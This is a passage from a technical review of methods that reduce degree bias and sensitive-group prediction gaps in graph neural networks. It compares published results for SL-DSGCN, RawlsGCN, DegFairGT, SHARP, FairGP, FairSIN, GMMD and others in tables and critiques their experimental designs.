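| ΔEO | 10.63 | 9.36 | 6.42 |

The training set is not the main reason for the difference. Zhu and colleagues used the same proportions for training, validation and testing as Lu and colleagues, but their ΔSP is more than three times as high. (The size in *FairGP* is itself uncertain, because another passage limits training to 1,000 nodes per class, which would mean at most 2,000.)

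Giving more weight to the rarer class usually lowers overall accuracy, so it may explain the 66%. It explains the low ΔSP less convincingly, because Lu and colleagues' own model, trained the same way but without its fairness penalty, had a ΔSP of 8.91 on Credit. Differences in architecture must therefore matter too, but the three papers vary too many settings at once to show how much each contributes.

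The labels for Pokec-n differ between papers. *FairGP* counts every field of work except one as positive, while Lu and colleagues count only fields 0 and 1 as positive. For the graph convolutional network, *FairGP* reports an accuracy of 66.5% and a ΔSP of 6.57, while Lu and colleagues report 84.9% and 1.56. A fairness method should therefore be compared only with baselines that share its labels and training procedure.

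### Estimating bias without demographic data

ΔSP and cross-tabulated audits both require the sensitive attribute, which is often missing. Zhu and colleagues propose GradDist, which searches the model's training errors for signs of separate groups.

GradDist uses the loss gradients of misclassified training nodes. It first draws a smooth curve of how common each gradient value is, then finds the two highest peaks, g₁ and g₂. The score is

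GradDist = |g₁ − g₂| / (largest gradient − smallest gradient).

If the gradients range from 0 to 2 and the peaks are at 0.5 and 1.5, GradDist is 0.5. Zhu and colleagues assume that the peaks correspond to two demographic groups that the model treats differently.

Researchers tested GradDist on three kinds of simulated network, with seven levels of bias in each. GradDist rose with the level of bias, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. These tests show that it can detect bias that they built in, but each correlation is based on only seven networks.

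In real networks, GradDist could miss a substantial gap between groups. The gradients of the two gender groups barely overlapped in the German dataset, but in Pokec-z the two groups' gradients overlapped completely, even though the ordinary graph convolutional network had a ΔSP of 8.2 points there.

GradDist could also indicate a gap between demographic groups where there is none, because its formula doesn't link the peaks to demographics. Misclassified nodes include false positives and false negatives, which may have different gradients. Low-degree and high-degree nodes may also have different gradients, so a model with strong degree bias but equal results for women and men could have a high GradDist.

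Zhu and colleagues smooth with a fixed width of 0.15, but on Pokec-z the groups' average gradients differed by only about 0.00002. Unless the gradients are rescaled first, smoothing at that width would merge such groups into a single peak. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that GradDist assumes exactly two groups and does not yet cover attributes with more than two values, such as race or region.

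## Which methods improve predictions for low-degree nodes?

Several methods make graph neural networks more accurate on low-degree nodes, but the gains vary widely between datasets. One method raised the score for nodes with a single link by 12 percentage points on Cora but only 3 on Pubmed. Some methods improve predictions for low-degree nodes but worsen them for better-connected ones. The experiments used networks of papers, products and web pages, so they did not measure effects on sensitive groups.

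### Four criteria for a remedy

Subramonian and colleagues offer no method of their own, but they derive four criteria from their theorems that any method should target:

- Neighbourhood diversity: low-degree nodes should draw on more distinct nodes, for example through added links.
- Prediction homogeneity: the nodes around a low-degree node should point more clearly to its correct class. One way to achieve this is to give low-degree nodes as many labelled nodes nearby as hubs have.
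- Matched representations: the representations of low-degree and high-degree nodes should have similar averages and similar spread.
- Equal learning speed: training should reduce the loss of low-degree nodes as quickly as that of hubs.

Diversity and homogeneity can conflict. In the one-layer example from the second section, adding two equally informative neighbours to a node with one link lowers the bound on its probability of error from 0.33 to 0.25. But if the new neighbours carry no evidence either way, and the node's own features and its original neighbour each supply half of the evidence for the correct class, the bound rises to 0.43 because the new neighbours dilute the original neighbour's evidence. A method that adds links therefore has to select informative neighbours.

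### Separate weights for each degree

An ordinary graph neural network multiplies every message by the same learned weights W. Tang and colleagues argue that one set of weights cannot suit all nodes, because high-degree nodes dominate training. Their method, SL-DSGCN, uses W + W_d instead, where d is the degree of the node that sends the message.

Learning a separate weight matrix W_d from scratch for each degree d would fail for degrees that few nodes have. SL-DSGCN instead uses a recurrent neural network to generate each matrix from the previous one, so W₃ comes from W₂. Similar degrees then get related weights, and the number of learned parameters stays fixed. In the experiments, all nodes with more than ten links shared one matrix.

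The method also creates additional labels, because low-degree nodes rarely have a labelled neighbour:

1. Label propagation assigns a provisional label to every unlabelled node, and the degree-specific network trains on these labels.
2. A second network, the teacher, learns from the true labels. It gives each unlabelled node another label and an uncertainty score c.
3. Nodes to which both steps assign the same label join the training set.
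4. The degree-specific network trains again, with a step size for node i of η · exp(−αcᵢ) · exp(βdᵢ).

The table shows the percentage of test nodes classified correctly. DEMO-Net, an older method, has degree-specific weights but no additional labels, while M3S has additional labels but no degree-specific weights.

| Network | Nodes with labels | Graph convolution | DEMO-Net | M3S | SL-DSGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
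| Cora | 0.5% | 35.9 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 53.6 |
| Cora | 4% | 75.7 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| Citeseer | 0.5% | 34.5 | 36.2 | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Citeseer | 4% | 58.7 | 59.9 | 63.0 | 64.5 |
| Pubmed | 0.03% | 48.0 | 48.2 | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| Pubmed | 0.09% | 63.3 | 63.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the additional labels. DEMO-Net is within about two points of the ordinary network in every row, whereas M3S gains 14 points on both Cora and Citeseer when labels are scarcest. The advantage shrinks as true labels become more common, so SL-DSGCN is mainly useful when very few true labels are available. Tang and colleagues also plotted accuracy by degree on Cora and Citeseer, where SL-DSGCN clearly improved on the ordinary network for low-degree nodes.

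The step size in the last stage works against the method's purpose. The factor exp(βdᵢ) gives larger steps to nodes with more links, and Tang and colleagues set β to 1. Unless they rescaled the degrees first, a node with ten links gets a step about 8,100 times as large as an equally certain node with one link. They justify the factor by observing that high-degree nodes have more influence and more reliable labels. The factor may improve overall accuracy, but it makes learning speeds less equal.

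### A filter that gives every node the same total weight

Kang and colleagues base their method, RawlsGCN, on the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which calls for maximizing the welfare of the worst-off group. They aim for equal average loss at every degree, which is not quite what the principle demands. For example, if low-degree nodes have a loss of 0.6 and hubs 0.3, raising the hubs' loss to 0.6 would make the losses equal without improving predictions for any node. Kang and colleagues guard against this by also minimizing the overall loss.

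RawlsGCN replaces the symmetric filter with a matrix whose rows and columns all sum to one. A standard way to compute such a matrix is to divide each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeat until the matrix stops changing. The following weights are for the third section's star with one hub and four leaves, with every node also linked to itself.

| Weight | Symmetric filter | Balanced filter |
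|---|---|---|
| Hub on itself | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Between the hub and each leaf | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Leaf on itself | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Hub's total | 1.46 | 1 |
| Each leaf's total | 0.82 | 1 |

The links from nodes to themselves are essential here. Without them, each leaf's whole weight would have to go to the hub, and the hub's column would sum to four.

RawlsGCN has two versions. One uses the balanced matrix as the model's filter. The other is the equal-weight training from the third section, which clearly helped only on the two Amazon networks. Neither version adds parameters, and Kang and colleagues report that both take almost the same time to train as an ordinary graph neural network.

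Balancing the weights makes a leaf rely more on its own features and gives it no new neighbours. If all five nodes had equally informative features, the ratio of the leaf's noise variance to its squared average would be 0.64 times a single node's under the balanced filter and 0.53 times under the symmetric one. RawlsGCN therefore addresses learning speed but slightly worsens diversity in this example.

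### Learned corrections

DegFairGNN, developed by Liu and colleagues, corrects the result of each round of message passing without changing the graph's links. One learned function adds information to the representations of low-degree nodes, and another removes information from those of high-degree nodes, both taking the node's degree into account. In their tests on the squirrel dataset, DegFairGNN reduced ΔDEO, the accuracy gap between degree groups, by about 11 points relative to an ordinary graph convolutional network.

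Tests by Hoang and colleagues, who developed a competing method, were less favourable to DegFairGNN. On the Amazon Computers network, it had a lower ΔDEO than a graph attention network (15.8 points against 18.3) but was much less accurate (74.8% against 90.1%). On Amazon Photo it was worse on both measures, with a ΔDEO of 18.8 points against 11.5 and an accuracy of 90.4% against 93.3%. It was more accurate than the attention network only on Cora and Pubmed, by about 1.4 points each.

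These tests may understate DegFairGNN's performance. Hoang and colleagues also report that GRACE, an older method, has an accuracy of 30.5% on the WikiCS network. *Mitigating Degree Bias Adaptively with Hard-to-Learn Nodes in Graph Contrastive Learning* reports an F1 score of about 0.75 for GRACE on the same network. A difference that large suggests that some of the competing methods were poorly tuned.

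### Virtual neighbours at test time

GraphPatcher (Ju, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds virtual neighbours to low-degree nodes at prediction time, without changing the trained model. It learns what to add by removing more and more of a node's links and generating virtual neighbours that bring the model's predictions back toward what they were before the removal.

In the small professional network from the first section, the site wrongly predicts that Dev is looking for a job, because averaging his own value of 2 with Ana's 8 gives 5. Adding a virtual neighbour with a value of 2 would lower the average of his neighbours from 8 to 5 and his result from 5 to 3.5, below the cut-off. But the generator has to produce that 2 without access to the right answer. It can use patterns from other nodes, but it cannot add new information about Dev.

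Ju and colleagues found that training aimed at low-degree nodes can harm predictions for high-degree ones. A model trained mostly on sparse neighbourhoods is less suited to dense ones. They therefore designed GraphPatcher to leave the original model unchanged and to train on both lightly and heavily altered nodes, which avoids the problem.

### Adding and removing real links

DegFairGT, the method of Hoang and colleagues, changes the network and then applies a graph transformer to it. It first sorts the nodes into five communities with similar features. For each node i, the candidates for new links are the nodes in the same community that are at most k links away. Each candidate j gets the score

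Dᵢⱼ = 1/√(dᵢdⱼ),

which is highest when both nodes have few links. The method then draws a new network at random, in which the link between i and j exists with probability

0.8 Aᵢⱼ + 0.2 Dᵢⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the nodes already have a link and 0 otherwise.

For example, a node with one link and 50 candidates for new links, each with four links, gains 50 × 0.2/√4 = 5 links on average and usually keeps the one it has. A hub with 100 links and 50 such candidates gains half a link on average and loses up to 20. An additional term in the training loss penalizes large changes to the original network, so that the method doesn't link every node to every other or delete most links.

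DegFairGT also accounts for graph structure in its attention score, which includes the usual score, a learned multiple of Dᵢⱼ, and a measure of how many nearby nodes i and j share. The model trains without labels by reconstructing node features and the probabilities of short random walks. A classifier then uses the resulting representations.

The table compares DegFairGT with a basic graph transformer. ΔDEO is in percentage points and uses the top and bottom 20% of nodes by degree.

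| Network | ΔDEO, basic | ΔDEO, DegFairGT | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, DegFairGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 14.1 | 4.3 | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Computers | 16.4 | 12.2 | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| Photo | 10.6 | 11.1 | 95.2% | 95.7% |
| WikiCS | 13.0 | 9.3 | 84.1% | 84.6% |

Accuracy rose on all four networks, so narrowing the gaps did not make predictions worse overall. ΔDEO fell by a large amount on Cora but did not fall on Photo. The result for Photo depends on the cut-off, however. When Hoang and colleagues compared the top and bottom 30% of nodes, ΔDEO fell from 10.9 points to 6.1.

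Hoang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately, using ΔDSP, the corresponding gap in predictions. On Cora, ΔDSP was 5.9 points with neither part, 4.9 with structural attention alone, and 3.5 with the changes to the links alone. Combining them brought almost no further reduction. On Computers, changing the links alone had almost no effect, but combining both parts lowered ΔDSP from 6.0 to 5.0 points. Without communities, ΔDEO on Photo was 18.5 points, much higher than the basic transformer's.

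The method's main drawback is that its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. WikiCS, with 11,701 nodes, has about 137 million ordered pairs, and a social network with a million members would have a trillion. Hoang and colleagues say the method in its present form is infeasible for extremely large graphs.

### More weight on nodes that are hard to learn

Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar representations to items that belong together and different ones to items that do not. A common version for graphs makes two altered copies of the graph by randomly dropping links and features. The model then learns to make the representations of each node's two copies similar to each other and different from those of all other nodes. Each node therefore has only one positive example, its copy in the other graph, and all other nodes count equally as negative examples.

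SHARP changes both features. It treats all nodes with the same label as positive examples, with extra weight on the node's own copy. Among nodes with other labels, it gives more weight to those the model scores as more similar, because the model is most likely to confuse these with the original node. If two such nodes have similarity scores of 3 and 1, the first counts three times as much as the second in the ordinary loss. SHARP multiplies each score by a weight proportional to that score, so the first counts nine times as much.

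SHARP does not explicitly use degree, but low-degree nodes were more common among the five negative examples it weighted most heavily for each node than in the network as a whole. If some training nodes have no labels, SHARP first trains on the labeled ones, then predicts labels for the rest and continues training with them.

In a test on Cora with 30% of the training labels withheld, the paper reports an F1 score of 0.827 for nodes with one link, compared with 0.708 for a graph attention network. The paper describes this as a gain of over 10%, meaning percentage points. The exact difference is 11.9 points, or 17% in relative terms.

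| Degree | Test nodes | Graph attention | Contrastive learning with labels | SHARP | SHARP's change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 0.708 | 0.769 | 0.827 | +11.9 |
| 2 | 226 | 0.810 | 0.807 | 0.860 | +5.0 |
| 3 | 223 | 0.830 | 0.802 | 0.853 | +2.3 |
| 4 | 134 | 0.903 | 0.872 | 0.916 | +1.3 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.901 | 0.889 | 0.892 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 52 | 0.769 | 0.762 | 0.790 | +2.1 |
| 7 | 25 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.924 | +4.4 |

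The gap between nodes with one link and those with three to seven fell from 15.0 points to 4.6. Using more positive examples without SHARP's new weights (fourth column) produces about half of the gain at degree one but lowers the score at every other degree, the kind of harm that Ju and colleagues describe. Adding the weights largely prevents these drops.

On Pubmed, with all training labels available, the score of nodes with one link rose from 0.836 to 0.871. Better-connected nodes improved almost as much, so the gap narrowed only from 7.7 points to 6.6. Some groups scored lower, such as nodes with six links on Cora, whose score fell by 6.2 points with all labels available. There are only 52 of these nodes, so the drop amounts to about three more errors.

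SHARP had the highest overall F1 score in 14 of 16 comparisons across four networks. With the attention network as its base and all labels available, it raised the score on Cora from 0.835 to 0.877, but the gains on Citeseer and WikiCS were at most 0.003. The improvement shrinks when less than about 30% of the training data has labels. SHARP also compares every training node with every other, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the network.

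### Networks under attack

An attacker can mislead a graph neural network by adding false links, and a node with few genuine links has little to set against them. De2GNN, the method of Fang and colleagues, combines a defence against such attacks with help for low-degree nodes:

1. It deletes links between nodes whose features are too dissimilar, since attackers tend to add links of this kind.
2. It trains a preliminary model on the cleaned network. Each node with at most five links whose class this model predicts confidently gets new links to the nodes that most clearly belong to the same class.
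3. It builds a second network from the features alone, linking each node to the nodes most similar to it.
4. It trains one graph neural network on each version and learns for each node how much weight to give to the two results.

Fang and colleagues used an attack called Metattack to add false links equal to 25% of the original number of links. The table gives the percentage of nodes classified correctly. The column for the best other defence gives the result for whichever of four older methods did best on the attacked network.

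| Network | Nodes | Graph convolution, intact | De2GNN, intact | Graph convolution, attacked | Best other defence, attacked | De2GNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | All | 83.4 | 82.4 | 45.7 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| Cora | Up to 5 links | 83.2 | 82.4 | 44.0 | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| Citeseer | All | 71.3 | 72.7 | 49.9 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| Citeseer | Up to 5 links | 70.1 | 71.6 | 47.8 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
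| Pubmed | All | 86.0 | 85.6 | 56.5 | 83.8 | 84.7 |
| Pubmed | Up to 5 links | 85.8 | 85.7 | 57.9 | 84.0 | 84.9 |

De2GNN is the best choice on all three attacked networks, but there is little reason to use it on an intact one. It is less accurate than an ordinary graph convolutional network on intact Cora, and on intact Citeseer it improves predictions for all nodes as much as for low-degree ones.

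Deleting suspicious links provides most of the benefit. Without that step, accuracy on low-degree nodes in the attacked Cora network falls from 74.9% to 62.7%, whereas leaving out the new links lowers it only to 71.8%. Adding more links per node did not help, and adding fewer often worked slightly better. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is because the preliminary model makes mistakes. A confident mistake would link a node to several members of the wrong class, making the error harder to correct.

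### How the methods meet the criteria

The assessments in the table are inferred from how each method works, because the papers generally report accuracy and gaps in predictions, not how much diversity or homogeneity changed.

| Method | Neighbourhood diversity | Prediction homogeneity | Matched representations | Equal learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL-DSGCN | no | yes, through additional labels | not directly | no, hubs get larger steps |
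| RawlsGCN | no | no | averages, but not spread | yes |
| DegFairGNN | no | not directly | yes | no |
| GraphPatcher | only through virtual neighbours | if these fit the class | not directly | no |
| DegFairGT | yes | if communities match classes | not directly | no |
| SHARP | no | not directly | partly, by tightening classes | partly |
| De2GNN | yes | if the predicted classes are right | no | no |

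No method clearly meets all four criteria, and the methods that improve diversity do little about learning speed. A natural next step would be to combine methods, for example by using DegFairGT's added links with a balanced training update like RawlsGCN's.

The published results can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments differ in training data and baselines. Tang and colleagues trained on at most 4% of the nodes, Fang and colleagues on 10%, and Hoang and colleagues on 60%. Low-degree nodes are much more likely to have a labelled neighbour when 60% of nodes are used for training, so a gain of five points in one paper may be harder to achieve than a gain of ten in another. Fang and colleagues compared De2GNN only with an ordinary network and other defences, while SHARP was compared mostly with other forms of contrastive learning.

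The balanced training update is the easiest option to try. SHARP has the strongest published results by degree when there are a reasonable number of labels and the network is not too large. When labels are very scarce, adding predicted labels seems to help more than using separate weights for each degree.

### Effects on sensitive groups

None of the experiments described here on SL-DSGCN, RawlsGCN, DegFairGNN, DegFairGT, SHARP or De2GNN measured gaps between sensitive groups. Even the RawlsGCN tests on co-author networks only compared nodes by degree.

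Reducing the accuracy gap between low-degree and high-degree nodes can also reduce the gap between groups that have different numbers of links. In the fourth section's example, 60% of one group and 30% of the other had a single link. Replacing the Pubmed scores used there with SHARP's scores on Cora would reduce the difference in error rates between the groups from 4.5 percentage points to 1.4. This assumes that SHARP helps both groups equally at each degree, which only a test on data about people could confirm.

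Methods that add links can also widen differences in predictions between sensitive groups. DegFairGT links nodes with similar features, and De2GNN links nodes with the same predicted class. If features or classes vary with age, many of the new links will join people of the same age group. The new links then raise both sensitive homophily and the number of neighbours in each average, which can make the groups easier to tell apart. The model could become more accurate for people with few links while its predictions for younger and older people move further apart.

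## Which methods limit the spread of sensitive information through high-degree nodes?

Two methods, FairGP and SF-GNN, limit the influence of high-degree nodes to narrow the gaps between sensitive groups. Both papers report small gaps, but their experiments do not show that limiting these nodes is the reason. Several other methods give each node more messages from the other sensitive group, regardless of degree. This appears to contradict FairGP's theory, which treats attention between groups as harmful. The results are easier to reconcile than the theories, because the gap depends largely on whether both groups receive information from the same mix of people.

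### Cutting attention between clusters

FairGP, the graph transformer of Luo and colleagues, works in three steps:

1. It adds the leading eigenvectors of the network to the node features, so that the features carry some information about the links.
2. METIS, a standard partitioning program, divides the nodes into 100 to 300 clusters of similar size while cutting as few links as possible.
3. The transformer computes attention within each cluster and sets all attention between clusters to zero.

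The division reduces computation. Pokec-z has 4.6 billion ordered pairs of users, but with 100 equal clusters the model needs only 46 million. Training for 100 passes through the data took 6.9 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds for the fastest competing transformer.

None of the steps refers to degree or to the sensitive attribute. If METIS divided the small professional network from the first section into two groups of four, it would have to cut at least three links. Four divisions cut exactly three, and one of them separates the younger members from the older ones. Ana, the hub, would then no longer reach any older member, but everyone would draw only on their own age group, which gave the largest possible ΔSP in the fifth section's example.

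The table shows ΔSP in percentage points, with the variation between runs where it matters for the comparison.

| Network | Attribute | Graph convolution | Next best method | FairGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Region | 7.32 | 0.53 ± 0.27 | 0.33 ± 0.12 |
| Pokec-z | Gender | 6.68 | 1.91 ± 1.02 | 1.18 ± 0.24 |
| Pokec-n | Region | 6.57 | 0.57 ± 0.19 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Pokec-n | Gender | 7.32 | 2.32 ± 0.33 | 1.89 ± 0.12 |
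| Credit | Age | 12.86 | 0.62 ± 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |

FairGP had the lowest ΔSP in every row and was 0.7 to 4.3 points more accurate than the graph convolutional network. Its lead over the next best method is about as large as the variation between runs.

An independent test of FairGP was less favourable. In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran FairGP's published code on Pokec-z with region as the sensitive attribute. FairGP had a ΔSP of 3.19 ± 1.48 points, compared with 2.28 ± 1.75 for an ordinary graph convolutional network. On Pokec-n, FairGP was slightly better, with 1.06 points against 1.68.

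Luo and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, but these ablations do not separate hubs from other nodes, because each change affects every node's attention regardless of degree. On Pokec-z, with region as the sensitive attribute, ΔSP rose from 0.33 to 1.07 points without the eigenvectors, to 2.14 without partitioning and to 2.44 without the step that removes attention between clusters. Random clusters narrowed the gap about as much as clusters of linked users, which also counts against an explanation that depends on which users are hubs.

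To test directly whether hubs spread sensitive information, researchers could keep the clusters but restore attention to nodes with more than 100 links. As a control, they would restore the same amount of attention to randomly chosen nodes. If hubs do spread sensitive information, ΔSP should rise more in the test than in the control.

### Weakening links around hubs

SF-GNN, the method of Lu and colleagues, does refer to hubs. It marks a link as prone to bias if both ends belong to the same sensitive group and the link also touches a hub or forms part of a triangle. During message passing, it gives a marked link the weight

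- 0 with probability p, and
- γ with probability 1 − p,

while every other link keeps a weight of 1. Lu and colleagues tried values of p from 0.1 to 0.3 and of γ from 0.7 to 0.9, so a marked link keeps between 49% and 81% of its weight on average.

Training also includes a penalty equal to a constant times the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The penalty acts directly on the quantity that ΔSP measures and would work without any filtering.

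SF-GNN defines a hub very broadly, as any node whose degree is at or above the 40th, 50th or 60th percentile, depending on the setting. With the cut-off at the median, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Grace are all hubs in the small network, and every link touches at least one of them. SF-GNN would therefore mark all five same-group links, including the one between Grace and Hugo. Larger networks are similar. For example, if the less connected half of the nodes had 20% of all link ends and links formed at random, only 4% of links would touch no hub.

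The ablation compares rules for choosing which links to filter. The table gives ΔSP in percentage points. Only one version omits the penalty, and the version that chooses links at random filters as many as the full method.

| Dataset | Full method | No penalty | No filtering | All same-group links | Same-group links at hubs | Same-group links in triangles | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
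| NBA | 2.29 ± 2.16 | 6.54 | 9.20 | 4.44 | 8.80 | 3.84 | 7.43 |
| German | 3.12 ± 3.11 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 2.12 |
| Credit | 1.48 ± 1.27 | 8.91 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Income | 3.38 ± 1.46 | 21.84 | 2.88 | 2.60 | 3.71 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| Pokec-n | 1.11 ± 0.12 | 0.57 | 1.42 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.11 | 1.06 |

On all five datasets, filtering only the same-group links at hubs gives a higher ΔSP than filtering all same-group links. The increase is larger than the full method's spread on NBA and Pokec-n and smaller on the other three. Lu and colleagues report no spreads for the other versions. The hub rule may do worse simply because it weakens fewer links. With such a low threshold, however, it should leave out few links, and some of the increases may be chance. Neither explanation supports the idea that links at hubs are especially harmful.

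Filtering random links gives a lower ΔSP than the full method on every dataset except NBA. Skipping filtering also gives a lower ΔSP on German, Credit and Income. These differences are within the full method's spread. On most datasets, the penalty affects ΔSP far more than targeted filtering does, although Lu and colleagues attribute the gains to the filtering. Without the penalty, ΔSP on Income rises from 3.38 to 21.84 points. On Pokec-n, however, ΔSP is lowest without the penalty.

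NBA is the only dataset where targeting seems to help a lot, but it is also the least reliable. As the seventh section showed, predictions unrelated to nationality would have a ΔSP of about nine points by chance on a test set of this size, so an average of 2.29 is suspiciously low. The settings may have been chosen using the test results, or the penalty may have covered the test players as well. With the largest penalty tested, the full method's ΔSP on NBA was 9.25 points, so the settings matter as much as the choice of links.

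### Adding messages from the other group

BeMap, the method of Lin and colleagues, samples each node's neighbours in every pass through the data so that the two groups are equally common among the node and its sampled neighbours. Counting Ana herself, her neighbourhood has four younger people and three older ones, so BeMap would drop one younger neighbour. It is more likely to keep neighbours whose own neighbourhoods are balanced. If a node's neighbours all share its group, no sample can be balanced, so BeMap keeps only a quarter of that node's neighbours, or four if that is more.

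Other methods add information instead of removing it. *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) proposes three versions of this approach. The simplest multiplies the weight of every link between groups by 1 + δ. Many nodes have no such links, so the second version trains a small neural network to estimate the average features of a node's neighbours in the other group from the node's own features. It then adds δ times this estimate to the node's features. The full version repeats the addition in each layer and trains against an adversary, a second model that tries to infer the sensitive attribute from the representations.

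The bias-offsetting method in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* rewires the network. It keeps links between groups, but where a link joins two people in the same group, it replaces the neighbour with the most similar person from the other group. On Pokec-n, where users have 16.53 neighbours on average, this raises the average number from the other region from 0.73 to 8.13. The number of users with no such neighbour falls from 46,134 to 8,183. The method then adds an adversary, as FairSIN does.

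GMMD, from Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks*, is not restricted to existing or rewired links. Alongside ordinary message passing, each round changes the representation Fᵢ of node i by an amount proportional to

Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (Fⱼ − Fᵢ),

where Pᵢⱼ is positive for nodes in different groups and negative for nodes in the same group. Nodes therefore move towards the other group and away from their own. The size of Pᵢⱼ is greatest for nodes with similar representations. The formula comes from taking one step to reduce a combined objective, which rewards similar representations for linked nodes and similar distributions for the two groups. To save time, training applies the group terms to a random sample with equal numbers from each group.

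The table shows the results with graph convolutional networks. Bail is the dataset that Lin and colleagues call Recidivism.

| Method | Network | ΔSP, ordinary | ΔSP, with method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeMap | Pokec-z | 8.86 | 1.45 | 70.6% | 68.9% |
| BeMap | Bail | 8.51 | 1.76 | 85.9% | 77.7% |
| FairSIN | Pokec-z | 3.95 | 1.49 | 66.8% | 67.8% |
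| FairSIN | Bail | 6.85 | 4.56 | 87.6% | 87.7% |
| Bias offsetting | Pokec-n | 3.75 | 0.67 | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| GMMD | German | 35.17 | 2.09 | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| GMMD | Bail | 7.35 | 2.83 | 84.6% | 85.0% |

All four methods narrowed the gap substantially, and only BeMap lost much accuracy. FairSIN's improvement came from its adversary as well as the added features. On Pokec-z, its ΔSP was 2.73 points with the added features alone, 1.98 with the adversary alone and 1.49 with both.

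FMP, from Jiang and colleagues, also builds a fairness objective into message passing, but its results vary widely between studies. Lin and colleagues measured a ΔSP of 31.4 points for FMP on NBA, compared with 4.0 for an ordinary graph convolutional network. Lu and colleagues found 7.7 points for FMP and 9.5 for the ordinary network.

### Small gaps that hide poor predictions

A model that predicts a positive label for everyone has a ΔSP and a ΔEO of zero. On Credit it is also 78% accurate, because 78% of the customers have a positive label. Ye and colleagues found that some fairness methods come close to this trivial solution. They measured the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label whom the model predicts to be positive.

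| Credit | Graph convolution | FairGP | FairSIN | FairGSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 75.1% |
| False positive rate | 46.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 41.5% |
| ΔSP | 14.63 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 5.09 |

FairSIN treated the two age groups alike on the Credit dataset because it gave nearly everyone the same prediction. FairGSE, which Ye and colleagues developed to avoid this problem, left a larger gap between the groups but distinguished between customers much better.

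Published results for other methods show the same warning signs. In tests by Luo and colleagues, FairGP was 78.1% accurate on Credit. GMMD was also 78.1% accurate, and its F1 score of 0.876 is the same as that of a model that always predicts the positive label. These figures do not prove that the models gave every customer the same label, but a low ΔSP on Credit means little without a false positive rate. The Pokec networks have about as many positive labels as negative ones, so predicting the same label for every node would be only about 50% accurate there.

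### Why opposite remedies can both work

As explained in the fourth section, if each group takes a share a of its messages from the other, averaging multiplies the difference between the group means by |2a − 1|. If the shares are unequal, a₀ for one group and a₁ for the other, the factor is |1 − a₀ − a₁|. The difference disappears when a₀ + a₁ = 1, because both groups then receive messages from the same mix of the two groups.

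The Pokec values in the following table are based on the assumption that both groups have the average share of links between regions. Yang and colleagues report that the average Pokec-z user has 19.23 links, 0.90 of which are between regions.

| Source of messages | Share from the other group | Difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Own group only | 0% | 100% |
| Links in Pokec-z | 5% | 91% |
| The same, with links between groups counted twice | 9% | 82% |
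| The same, with links between groups counted 11 times | 35% | 30% |
| Pokec-n after bias offsetting | 49% | 2% |
| Other group only | 100% | 100%, reversed |

As the table shows, Pokec-z has so few links between regions that even doubling their weight hardly changes the mix. This is why changing link weights alone did little for FairSIN on that dataset, where ΔSP fell only from 3.95 to 3.53 points. The table also shows that adding too many messages from the other group would recreate the difference in reverse. The formula by Cui and colleagues in the seventh section has the same property, since the correlation is zero when links within and between groups are equally common.

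According to FairGP's theory, the best option is the first row of the table, in which the whole difference remains. But in a transformer that spreads its attention evenly, unlike in a network that follows links, everyone draws on the same mix of people, so a₀ + a₁ is already 1. Random clusters leave that mix roughly unchanged, so their success is compatible with the success of BeMap and FairSIN, even though FairGP's theory is not.

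The result for METIS clusters is harder to explain. On Pokec-z, each cluster should consist mostly of people from one region, which ought to preserve the regional difference, yet Luo and colleagues report a ΔSP of only 0.33 points. The trained model may rely mainly on each user's own features and make little use of attention. Measuring how much attention crosses between regions, and how much the predictions change without attention, would help test this explanation.

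The GMMD experiments offer some direct evidence that the initial mix of sensitive groups among a node's neighbours matters. Giving more weight to agreement between linked nodes lowered ΔSP on Bail but raised it on German, where links within the sensitive group are more common. In Bail, 46% of the average defendant's neighbours belong to the other racial group, so averaging over them already makes the groups' representations more similar. FairSIN correspondingly had less room to improve on Bail than on the Pokec networks.

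Messages from the other group preserve accuracy only if they help to predict the label. GMMD's similarity weights seem to give such messages more influence, because Zhu and colleagues found that pairs of nodes from different groups were more similar when they had the same label.

When a model uses the symmetric filter, equal numbers of neighbours from each group may not have equal influence, because the filter divides each message by the square root of the sender's degree. Suppose a node has one neighbour from its own group with four links and one from the other group with 100. The own-group neighbour counts five times as much. A method that balances the total weights of the two groups would avoid this problem.

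### Reducing both kinds of bias

The experiments on these methods measure group gaps, and those in the previous section measure accuracy by degree. None measures both, so they do not show whether reducing one kind of bias also reduces the other. The closest experiment, by Lin and colleagues, compares ways to sample neighbours. Uniform sampling gives all neighbours the same chance of being chosen. Degree-based sampling makes the chance proportional to d^0.75, where d is the neighbour's degree, so a neighbour with 100 links is 11 times as likely to be chosen as one with four.

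| Network | ΔSP, uniform | ΔSP, favouring hubs | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, favouring hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 4.98 ± 0.78 | 5.85 ± 1.46 | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| NBA | 3.70 ± 1.18 | 4.25 ± 1.60 | 72.7% | 71.6% |
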